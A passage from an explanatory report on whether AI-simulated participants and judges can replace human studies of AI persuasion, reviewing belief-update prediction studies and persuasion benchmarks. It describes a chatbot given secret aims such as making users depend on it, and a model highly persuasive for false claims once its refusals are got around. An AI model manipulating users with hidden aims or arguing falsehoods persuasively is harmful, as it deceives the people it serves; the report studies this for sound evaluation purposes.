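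Those judges assessed human liars, and newer models may do better. More recent work on how beliefs change is only partly encouraging. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three subjects, including universal basic income, before and after they read Reddit comments. Six AI models then tried to predict each person's final view.

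When given a person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias. Their individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. None of the six could predict people's starting views, and adding a person's age, personality and other traits did not consistently help. A developer would therefore have to survey real people before each simulation, which removes part of the saving. Newer and more capable models were not always more accurate.

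The simulated participants changed their views more often than people did, but by less. They also differed less from one another in which comments convinced them. A simulated panel could therefore underestimate large changes in belief and overlook the minority who are easiest to deceive.

Predictions were also imprecise in conversations with hidden aims. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations, the chatbot had a secret aim, such as making the user depend on it. AI models' predictions of how far people's beliefs would shift correlated with the real shifts at about 0.3 to 0.5, explaining roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models overestimated the shifts and others underestimated them. Scores from four existing automated methods for spotting manipulation or persuasion did not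 track the size of the shifts.

Which model looks most dangerous can also depend on the choice of automated test. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same 15 models, mostly with an AI playing the person being persuaded. Seven models came first on at least one test. Across the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, and zero among the five most capable models.

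Part of the disagreement arose because some models refused. When told to argue for a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs in which it argued as instructed, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A developer that saw only the lower score might think the model was bad at deceiving people, when it was very good at it but often refused. Someone who got around the refusals would have access to the more persuasive behavior.

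Simulated judges can still be useful as a warning. If their miss rate jumps, the developer should bring the next human study forward. If it stays the same, the expiry date should not move, because a change that affects people may not affect the judges' miss rate. To learn how far to trust the warning, the developer can give the judges the same conversations that participants saw in each human study and compare the two groups' misses and false alarms. It should also keep the judging model unchanged between studies, since an update to the judge could look like a change in the model under test.
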